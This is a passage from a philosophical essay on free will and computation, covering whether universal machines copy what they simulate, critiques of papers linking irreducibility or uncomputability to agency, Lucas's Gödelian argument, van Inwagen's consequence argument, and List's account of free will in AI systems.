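Whether this conjecture is true, or even interesting, depends on which functions count as simple. If the only simple function is the one that leaves a configuration unchanged, a machine simulates only machines that go through exactly the same configurations. Suppose instead that every computable function is simple, and take a clock, a machine that ignores its input and makes one mark on its tape at each step. The clock then simulates every machine T under the definition, because a function φ can take the clock's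 input, count its t marks, run T on that input for t steps and return the result, even though it is φ that computes T's steps.

Allowing only fast functions doesn't solve this. After t steps, the clock has made t marks, so φ can run T for one step per mark as it reads the tape. This takes time proportional to the length of the tape, and with a stricter time limit φ couldn't read all of its input.

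Krumm and Müller also describe a universal machine that hides its copy of T. It simulates T step by step but encrypts T's work tape, combining each bit with a key bit that takes exponentially long to calculate. At each step it decrypts only the cell it needs, encrypts the cell it has finished with and erases its calculations. It gives the right output for every T, but no function we would call simple could recover T's whole configuration.

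Their argument about this machine is informal and makes three assumptions:

- The function φ reads what the machine has already simulated and doesn't run T itself.
- The machine's intermediate calculations give φ no substantial help with the decryption.
- For at least one machine in the diverse set, the only way to recover the configuration is to break the encryption.

The encrypting machine still seems to contain a copy of T, since it holds every part of T's configuration and decrypts each part when needed. This suggests the problem is with the definition, not the idea behind it. Krumm and Müller likewise conclude that φ should preserve structure but needn't be simple. If a small change turns one configuration of T into another, a small change to U's configuration should represent that change.

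The clock fails this test. Suppose a 10-bit input makes T write 10^100 bits before it stops. Changing any one of those bits gives a close neighbour of T's final configuration, so there are at least 10^100 such neighbours. But a clock configuration consists only of an input and a time, and there aren't enough similar inputs and times to represent them all. Krumm and Müller calculate that at least one neighbour has no matching clock configuration within a distance of 107, where distance is the changes to the input plus the difference in time.

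The encrypting machine seems to pass, because changing one bit of T's tape changes one bit of the encrypted tape. But a cipher that mixed many cells would turn a small change into a large one, and a machine using it might fail. Krumm and Müller doubt that counting changed bits is the best way to define closeness, and suggest that the definition may have to reflect what each machine does.

Krumm and Müller's final conjecture is that every universal machine simulates a sufficiently diverse set of machines through structure-preserving functions. Neither "sufficiently diverse" nor "close" has an exact definition yet, so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture. They have shown that a textbook machine copies what it simulates and that several natural definitions of copying fail. In the revised paper, they add that being unable to formalise an idea is often a sign that it is wrong.

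The revised paper also restates the informal conjecture as the claim that there is a large class of machines that every universal machine has to copy on most inputs. This is very demanding, because it excludes any process whose outputs we can get by an essentially different method. For example, one program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. We can modify a universal machine to run the merging program whenever it is given the swapping program, so the swapping program is not in the class.

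Even if the conjecture were proved, it might not apply to John, because it is about machines that can take infinitely many inputs. If John's brain and apartment have only finitely many possible states, an enormous table could list his breakfast for each one. A computer with the table could look up the answer without representing any of his thoughts. But someone would have to fill in the table first, presumably by running copies of John.

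### A claimed proof that autonomy implies undecidability

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove that for any truly autonomous agent, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them. The paper is a preprint and lists no journal that has reviewed it.

Azadi first describes irreducibility in the usual way, as the lack of any method much faster than running the process. The formal definition is different. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A process P is irreducible if there is a constant c such that, for almost all inputs i:

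K(P(i)|i) ≥ (running time of P on i) − c

But P is a program that outputs P(i) when given i, so K(P(i)|i) can't exceed the length of P by more than a constant, however long P runs. If P is 1,000 bits long and takes a billion steps, K(P(i)|i) is still at most about 1,000. The inequality can therefore hold for almost all inputs only if P's running time on those inputs has a fixed upper limit. As a result, the definition counts a thermostat that always takes five steps as irreducible, with c = 5, but excludes a cellular automaton that runs for longer on longer inputs, which is the kind of process it was meant to cover.

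The same mistake affects Azadi's claim that an irreducible system generates new information at every step. Azadi says that the shortest description of its history grows in proportion to the number of steps. But the rule, the starting state and the number of steps are enough to reconstruct a deterministic system's history. Only the number of steps changes as the system runs, and writing down a million takes just 20 binary digits.

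Azadi's paper begins by defining autonomy with three conditions: the agent has internal states that don't depend only on its immediate input, it chooses actions partly by its own internal logic, and it can both read and change its environment. The main theorem doesn't depend on this definition. Azadi then argues that an autonomous agent able to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, which means it can run any program if it has enough memory.

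The argument depends on the phrase "arbitrary goals". One of the goals in the proof is to reach the state in which a simulated universal machine accepts its input. An agent that can pursue every goal of this kind can already run any program, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Without the phrase, the theorem is false. A thermostat that waits five minutes before restarting the heating has internal states, its own logic partly determines what it does, and it both measures and changes the room's temperature. It meets all three conditions but has far too few states to run every program. Azadi shows how to build an agent that simulates a universal machine, but not that every autonomous agent can do so.

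If an agent is Turing-complete, no algorithm can determine, for every starting state, whether the agent will ever reach a given state. This is the halting problem again. As with Lloyd's deciders, this result doesn't make the agent's behaviour from any single starting state undecidable. It also doesn't distinguish autonomous systems from others, since an ordinary universal computer with unlimited memory has the same property.

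Azadi next argues that undecidability implies irreducibility, because a fast way to predict an agent's states would let us decide the undecidable question. But even if we could instantly calculate the agent's state at any future time, we would still have to check infinitely many future times to learn that it never reaches a particular state. So a process can be predictable without simulating every step and still raise undecidable questions.

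Azadi also says that no AI system can have genuine agency, however complex it is. The paper cites another author for this claim and doesn't derive it from the theorems. A program with unlimited memory could meet all three conditions for autonomy and be Turing-complete, so the exclusion of AI must rest on some other premise.

### Acts that cannot be computed beforehand

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, identify free will with behaviour that no program can compute. Such behaviour would look undetermined within a physical theory but be deterministic in a higher-order theory. Opacity is similar, because a system stronger than S can often prove what an agent opaque to S will do. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that experiments generally can't demonstrate free will, and that people can apparently only experience it for themselves.

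Jérôme Clech, a researcher at the French Air and Space Force's centre for strategic studies, wrote two preprints on related ideas in September 2026. Neither names a journal that has reviewed it. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) sets out conditions for a strong kind of free act. More than one continuation must be possible, and earlier causes must not force any of them. The situation must not already identify which one will happen. The act must come from the agent, not from chance or outside interference.

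These conditions don't depend on how much computation is needed. If an agent's own deterministic rule settles what it will do, the act is determined, even if the rule would take longer than the age of the universe to run. In Clech's words, "An expensive determination is still a determination." A compatibilist can agree with this and deny that determination removes freedom. But if freedom requires an open future, irreducibility can't make an agent free.

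Clech proves that three claims can't all be true:

- A free act is the first thing in the situation to identify which continuation happens.
- Adding a device that only reads the situation and records a prediction doesn't make a free act unfree.
- Such a device could contain a perfect predictor.

If the device contained a perfect predictor, its record would identify the continuation before the act did, so the act would no longer come first, even though adding the device was supposed to make no difference. Someone who thinks a person is still free when a sealed envelope contains a correct prediction of their act can avoid this contradiction by dropping the requirement that the act come first.

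Clech keeps the requirement and assumes that any polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, could be put in such a device, so no polynomial-time program correctly predicts all the acts of a free agent. Clech also assumes that every act leaves a short record that a fast test can check against a description of the situation before the act, and that the test accepts only records of what actually happened. If P = NP, a fast program could find a record that passes the test and read the act from it in advance. So P ≠ NP if any family of free acts meets all these assumptions.

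This theorem is conditional, and Clech doesn't claim to have shown that human decisions meet its assumptions. No finite amount of behavioural data could rule out the existence of a fast predictor.

The assumptions are also hard to justify together. Clech lets the device run any polynomial-time program, however little time there is before the act. But if the available time doesn't matter, there seems to be no reason to exclude slower programs. Clech proves that the act is computable in advance, since a slow program could try every possible record and return the one that passes. If the device could run slow programs, it could predict every act that leaves such a record, and no agent could meet all the assumptions.

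In the other preprint, *Ontological Free Will as Incompressible Information Adjunction*, Clech (2026) recognises a related problem, which is that a test that picked out a single continuation using only the situation before the act would already select the act in advance. Clech therefore uses records that become available only after the act. Clech also makes the much stronger assumption that, for n yes-or-no choices, any program that outputs each choice from the history before it must be at least n − c bits long, where c is a constant.

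No short program could predict all these choices, even with unlimited time. A 1,000-bit predictor, for example, would be far too short to describe a million choices. This needs little proof because it is almost the same as the assumption. By Clech's theorem, any later records that let us reconstruct the choices must contain nearly n bits of information.

To show that the assumption is consistent, Clech uses a counting argument that also applies to a fair coin. With c = 10, the chance that an endless series of tosses ever violates the assumption is less than one in a thousand. So the assumption can't distinguish a free agent from a coin. Clech accepts that interpreting the model as free will is a separate choice, and that the mathematics doesn't show that people fit the model.

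### Irreducible processes and proofs

Any process that stops is transparent to PA, including an irreducible one, although the proof of its result may be very long. But no proof in S, however long, settles what an agent opaque to S does.

An agent can also be opaque without being hard to predict. A reader who assumes that S is sound can predict Slepnev's agent without copying it, because the reader doesn't need to repeat the oracle's search through infinitely many proofs.

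A proof that traces a run is a kind of copy, because it writes out the machine's configuration at every step. A program could search the proofs of PA in order of length until it finds a proof of what T outputs on input x. If PA is sound, this program is a universal machine, because PA proves the result of every finished run. When T's run has no proof shorter than a trace, the program has to write out T's configurations before answering, as Krumm and Müller would expect. But if T counts to 10^100 and then returns 1, the program finds a proof of a few lines without copying the count.

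## Whether opacity supplies what free will requires

Philosophers connected Gödel's theorems with free will long before anyone designed an agent to be opaque. The best-known attempt is *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), in which the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. He offered this as an answer to the old fear that science shows people to be automata.

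### Lucas's argument

Lucas's opponent claims that some machine can do everything a mind can do. The argument against that machine goes like this:

1. A machine has a fixed number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and capable of arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which in effect states that the system does not prove it.
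3. The machine therefore can't produce this sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of her mind.

Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. A randomising device doesn't help either if it only chooses between operations the rules already permit. Alan Turing had objected that nobody can triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied by comparing the dispute to a game in which his opponent names one machine and Lucas only has to find something that machine can't do.

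The weak point is step 4. Gödel proved that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, so the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model her mind, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent, which a consistent machine can't prove about itself. Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, and an inconsistent machine can prove every sentence, including this one.

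Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake. He said that we withdraw one side of a contradiction when we notice it, and that we aren't willing to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thought that a mind may argue informally for its own consistency, and that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

This is a reasonable answer to Putnam, but we can assume that we are consistent without knowing it. Lucas also has to judge whether any machine his opponent names is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of a machine that reasons in PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. This system is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true, so Lucas would have to settle the conjecture before he could say whether the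 machine is consistent.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Suppose that everything an ideal human mind could prove is true, and that some machine could prove exactly the same things. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a truth that the machine can neither prove nor refute, so the mind can't settle it either. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

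Koellner shows that the either-or conclusion follows from explicit assumptions about truth and about what an ideal mind could prove. William Reinhardt had shown that the same assumptions are consistent with the ideal mind being a machine, so they can't yield Lucas's conclusion. Timothy Carlson showed that the mind could even know it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. The assumptions are generous, since the ideal mind knows every truth of logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Avron (2020) lists half a dozen works that criticise even the weaker, either-or conclusion.

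In the 1961 paper, Lucas claims to have removed only the argument from mechanism, and accepts that many other arguments against free will remain. He goes further in his book *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). According to Swinburne's memoir *John Lucas* (2022), Lucas first argues in the book that determinism would deprive people "of any real say in the course of events". He then argues that if physical determinism were true, a person's beliefs and ways of drawing conclusions would form a formal system, which Gödel's theorem is supposed to rule out. Swinburne notes a gap in the second argument, because a system that captured someone's reasoning would still have to show when she acts on her beliefs and when she doesn't.

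Even if Lucas's argument worked, it wouldn't show that an opaque agent is free. Lucas takes the unprovable sentence to show a limit of the machine, and he attributes freedom to the person who can see that the sentence is true. Nesov suggests the reverse, that an agent is free because a statement about it is unprovable. By Lucas's standard, the free one in Slepnev's example would be the reader who works out that the agent takes action 1, not the agent. The program that presses a button if it finds a contradiction is also opaque to S, although it is an ordinary machine.

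### What S leaves open and what the agent could do

If Slepnev's agent, A, is opaque to S, then S rules out neither taking one box nor taking both. It doesn't follow that both actions are open to A, just as a detective's failure to rule out a suspect doesn't give the suspect the power to commit the crime.

A defender of opacity can reply that the detective lacks evidence, whereas S has all of A's code and still can't rule out either action. That difference is real, but the button program shows that it isn't enough for free will. S has all of that program's code too and can't prove that the program won't press the button, even though the program never will if S is consistent.

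"Could have done otherwise" has two ordinary senses. In the weaker sense, A could have taken both boxes if it would have done so given a good enough reason. This is true of A, which would take both if that paid 2,000,000, but it is equally true of the agent in Fallenstein's tutorial whose choice PA can prove. In the stronger sense, A could have taken both boxes only if it could have done so with everything the same, including the code and the world. Under those conditions, A takes one box every time.

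Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known defence of the view that free will needs the stronger sense. Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about whether it is. Van Inwagen uses two rules. If p is necessarily true, then N(p). And if N(p) and N(if p then q), then N(q). Now suppose that determinism is true and that a woman raises her hand:

1. Necessarily, if the world was in a certain state long ago, then if the laws of nature hold, she raises her hand. This is what determinism means.
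2. By the first rule, nobody has a choice about the conditional in step 1.
3. Nobody has a choice about the state of the world long ago. By the second rule, nobody has a choice about "if the laws hold, she raises her hand".
4. Nobody has a choice about the laws. By the second rule again, nobody has a choice about whether she raises her hand.

It is a mathematical fact that A's code returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, so by the first rule nobody has a choice about that. If A also has no choice about which code it has, it has no choice about taking one box.

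The argument doesn't require that anyone can prove what the agent does. The first rule covers all necessary truths, including those that S doesn't prove. If we restricted the rule to truths that S proves, the argument would no longer apply to A. But it would no longer apply to the button program either, so we would have no reason to deny that the program has a choice about pressing the button. And A would lose its choice as soon as we restated the rule with a stronger system.

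Philosophers have attacked the second rule more directly. Suppose a coin stays in someone's pocket all day. She can't make it land heads, so she has no choice about the fact that it doesn't. The same is true of tails. The two rules then imply that she has no choice about the fact that it lands neither way. But she does have a choice about that, because she could toss it. Van Inwagen accepted this counterexample and redefined "having a choice" to avoid it. Neither the counterexample nor the new definition involves proofs.

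Christian List agrees with van Inwagen that a free agent must have alternative possibilities, but denies that determinism removes them. His paper *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025, forthcoming in *Synthese*) gives three conditions for free will. The agent must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must control what it does. List argues that the second condition concerns the level at which we describe agents, and that a system can be deterministic at one level of description but not at another.

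Suppose a robot's circuits can be in state 1 or state 2 just before it picks a café. From state 1 it always goes left, and from state 2 it always goes right. The robot has the same beliefs and goals in both states, since either way it wants coffee and thinks either café will do. Its beliefs and goals therefore leave both actions possible, even though the exact state of its circuits allows only one.

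Van Inwagen could reply that the robot is in fact in state 1 and has no choice about that, so the more general description leaves out the fact that settles the matter. List answers that explanations of behaviour depend on alternatives. Political scientists explain a vote by assuming that the voter could choose between parties and compared them. For List, needing such explanations is evidence that the choice is real, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. This may be enough for what people usually mean by "could", but it doesn't give the robot any power over which state its circuits are in, which is what the consequence argument is about.

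Opacity doesn't provide alternatives of List's kind. In his alternatives, the robot has the same beliefs and goals but the details of its circuits vary, and each combination is physically possible. With opacity, every detail of A's code stays the same, and A takes both boxes only in models of S where the arithmetic is different. No agent can bring about such a model.

A may not count as free under List's test in any case. He considers a chess program that gives every legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. We could call this a choice, but we could also describe the program as a function from positions to moves, which explains its play equally well. List thinks we should ascribe free will only when talk of choice clearly explains more. He adds, however, that if we can define the function only by referring to the program's goals, we may not have removed choice from the explanation.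 Slepnev's three-step agent seems much like the chess program. If we added a consistency clause to the chess program, S could no longer prove what it would play, but talk of choice would explain its play no better.

### An agent built by a manipulator

An agent can have alternatives in List's sense and still seem to be someone else's instrument. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, uses this idea in an argument with four cases. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons after thinking it over. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case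 and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

Becoming opaque does not seem enough to make Plum the source of his own actions. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to collect $10 for her rather than $5. She can use either of two agents from Fallenstein's tutorial, which differ only in which proof they look for first. Both take the $10, as she intends, but PA can prove this of only one of them. If opacity made an agent the source of its actions, she could give her tool that status by swapping the order of two searches.

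It makes little difference if the agent makes itself opaque. When A adopts the consistency clause, the new agent does whatever A would have done, so whatever the manipulator put into A is still there. A's choice to adopt the clause was also transparent, and the manipulator could have planned it.

A manipulator who trusted only S, however, couldn't work out what the opaque agent would do, and this might free the agent from her control. But she would also lose control if she wrote the agent's code by rolling dice, and few people would say that this would make the agent the source of its actions.

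Some compatibilists reject Pereboom's argument because they think an agent's origins matter less than how it works now. List cites Kendy Hess, who defends such a view of corporations. She thinks corporations act freely, even though other people set them up, because they act from their own "actional springs" and respond to reasons by their own mechanisms. If she is right, a designed agent can be the source of what it does. A would then be the source of its actions, if at all, because it compares payoffs, which transparent agents also do. Krumm and Müller's computational sourcehood doesn't favour opacity either, because a reader can predict A without copying it.

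### Whether acting against proofs is a kind of control

Suppose A has a third action, burning both boxes, which pays nothing. If S proved that A does not burn the boxes, the diagonal step would make A burn them. The rule triggers an action regardless of its payoff, much as a tap on the knee makes the leg kick regardless of what is in front of the foot.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the process that produces an action must be able to recognise reasons and, in some possible case, act on them. Taken alone, the diagonal step fails this test. But if S is sound, the step never fires, and A's action comes from comparing payoffs. That comparison passes the test because A chooses differently when the payoffs change.

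A also seems to pass List's test for control. He counts a mental state as controlling an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. His example is a committee member raising an arm to vote "yes". The intention to vote "yes" explains this better than the exact state of the voter's neurons, because the arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently. A's preference for more money plays the same role, since A would have taken both boxes if it had preferred less money.

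The diagonal step never fires, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that it makes A free. Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had been about to decide differently. Many philosophers agree with Frankfurt that the man is responsible, although he couldn't have done otherwise, because the other person played no part in what he did. If someone who never intervenes can't take away the man's responsibility, it is hard to see how a diagonal step that never fires could make A responsible.

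This comparison is imperfect, because the diagonal step keeps spurious payoffs out of A's reasoning even when it doesn't fire. That adds to A's control, but opacity itself isn't the reason, since the consistency clause makes an agent just as opaque without keeping those payoffs out.

When the diagonal step does fire, A's reasons no longer determine what it does. With the unsound system W, for example, the step made A take both boxes and lose the million.

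Acting against predictions can still be a sensible policy. A diplomat might take a different route to work each day so that kidnappers can't plan an ambush. Nothing about the roads favours the route she takes on a given morning, but the policy responds to a danger, and she would drop it if the danger passed. The diagonal step also has a purpose, to prevent misleading payoffs. But A can't drop the step, even in a world like Fallenstein's, where its method leads it to the worse action and it has no way of noticing. An agent that could weigh the step's drawbacks and remove it would have more control than A, even though removing it might make the agent transparent.

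### Whether a free agent has to be unpredictable

List argues that opacity doesn't supply what free will requires. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants. His friends know this and can predict his order, just as Lloyd's wife could predict what her husband would have for lunch because she knew what he liked. List still faces a choice each time, and the order is still up to him.

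List treats Martin Luther's case in the same way. When the Church demanded that Luther withdraw his criticisms, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this as evidence that a choice can be free without alternatives. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, but could take it only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Someone who knew those values could have predicted his answer.

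For the opposing view, List cites AI research that connects free will with unpredictability, including Krausová and Hazan's *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) and later papers by Sanchis and Hadley. The keywords of Krausová and Hazan's paper include "indeterminism" and "real random generator", which suggests they are interested in physical chance and not only in complexity.

A good argument for this view is that people can use predictions to control someone. Suppose List's friends knew what he would order from any menu. They could get him to eat almost anything by choosing the right restaurant. Although he would choose for his own reasons each time, they would decide what he chose. Someone with a table of his responses to every situation could run his whole life this way. So perhaps a free agent needs some protection from being predicted. List's own example doesn't answer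 this argument, because in it his friends predict only one kind of choice and do nothing with the prediction.

How we assign responsibility seems to support the same conclusion. If engineers can foresee everything their machine will do, we blame them for what it does. In an abstract for the conference volume *Beyond AI* (Romportl, Ircing et al., 2013), J. Storrs Hall asks when the blame should pass to a machine whose builders couldn't have predicted its actions. Lucas wrote that a machine would begin to have a mind of its own once it was "no longer entirely predictable and entirely docile". He added that its surprising actions would have to be intelligent, not just mistakes or random shots.

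The restaurant example shows that predictions give people power, but the threat to List's freedom comes from the friends who use that power. If they let him choose the restaurant, his order is just as predictable and nobody is steering him. Unpredictability would protect him from people who wanted to steer him, but it wouldn't make his choices his own, just as a lock protects a house without making anyone its owner. Lucas's condition about intelligence matters for the same reason. A random generator would make the friends' table of predictions unreliable, but only by sometimes making List order a glass of wine he didn't want.

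Opacity to S is weak protection because it stops only a manipulator who relies on proofs in S. Someone who assumes that S is sound can still predict what the agent will do, and if the agent is an ordinary program, so can anyone with a fast enough computer.

### Whether opacity harms an agent

Engineers call an AI system opaque when nobody can understand why it does what it does. List thinks this opacity gives them a reason to build systems that act on recognisable beliefs and goals. People usually want to know why a system did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. An explanation in terms of goals answers that question by comparing the two options.

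An agent that is opaque to S can still be easy to understand. The payoffs that S proves for each choice explain why A took one box rather than both. A's reasons are therefore available within S, even though S cannot prove which action A takes.

Opacity does more damage to an agent's dealings with others. FairBot, for example, cooperates only with opponents that it can prove will cooperate, so it defects against an agent that is opaque to its proof search. Anyone who relied only on proofs in S would have little reason to trust such an agent's promises, even if it always kept them.

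Opacity can also interfere with the agent's own plans. Suppose A can put $100 into an account today. Tomorrow it will either claim the account, which then pays $200, or abandon it and get nothing. If tomorrow's choice is opaque to S, and S can't derive it from today's choice, S can't prove whether depositing the money leads to $200 or to nothing. It therefore proves no payoff for depositing, and A gives up at step 2. A person in the same position would expect to claim the money. A could avoid the problem by choosing a plan for both days at once, but it would then have to settle tomorrow's action today.

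### A sceptic's view

Sceptics such as Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky hold that people never have free will. As List describes their view, everything we call a choice results from a physical system evolving under the laws of nature, and we control it no more than we control a reflex. Opacity gives them no reason to change their minds, because A's action still follows from its code and its world, and A chose neither.

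Opacity could even help a sceptic to explain why an agent might wrongly believe that it is free. An agent that reasoned about itself only in S would find that S ruled out none of its actions, and it could easily mistake this limit of S for a power of its own. Likewise, Gödel wrote that if the human mind were a machine that couldn't fully understand its own workings, it would mistake this inability for "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". Lloyd gives a similar explanation of the impression of freedom, based on how long decisions take.

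Sceptics also object to accounts like List's. In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière discusses Sam Harris's complaint that any definition of free will compatible with determinism leaves out what made free will attractive. List replies that courts have never required anything more. A judge distinguishes a planned murder from harm someone causes while sleepwalking, without requiring the murderer to have broken the laws of nature or formed his own character.

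A threat of prison may deter a murderer but not a sleepwalker, so a sceptic can accept the judge's distinction between them and still deny that the murderer deserves to suffer for what he did. List's definition of free will doesn't settle whether the murderer deserves it, because List holds that moral responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will. He thinks great apes, for example, probably have free will but aren't responsible for what they do.

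The judge's distinction between the murderer and the sleepwalker doesn't depend on which of them is opaque. Suppose the sleepwalker's movements depended on a clause about the consistency of PA and the murderer's plan did not. PA could then prove what the murderer would do but not what the sleepwalker would do, and the judge would still convict the murderer and acquit the sleepwalker.
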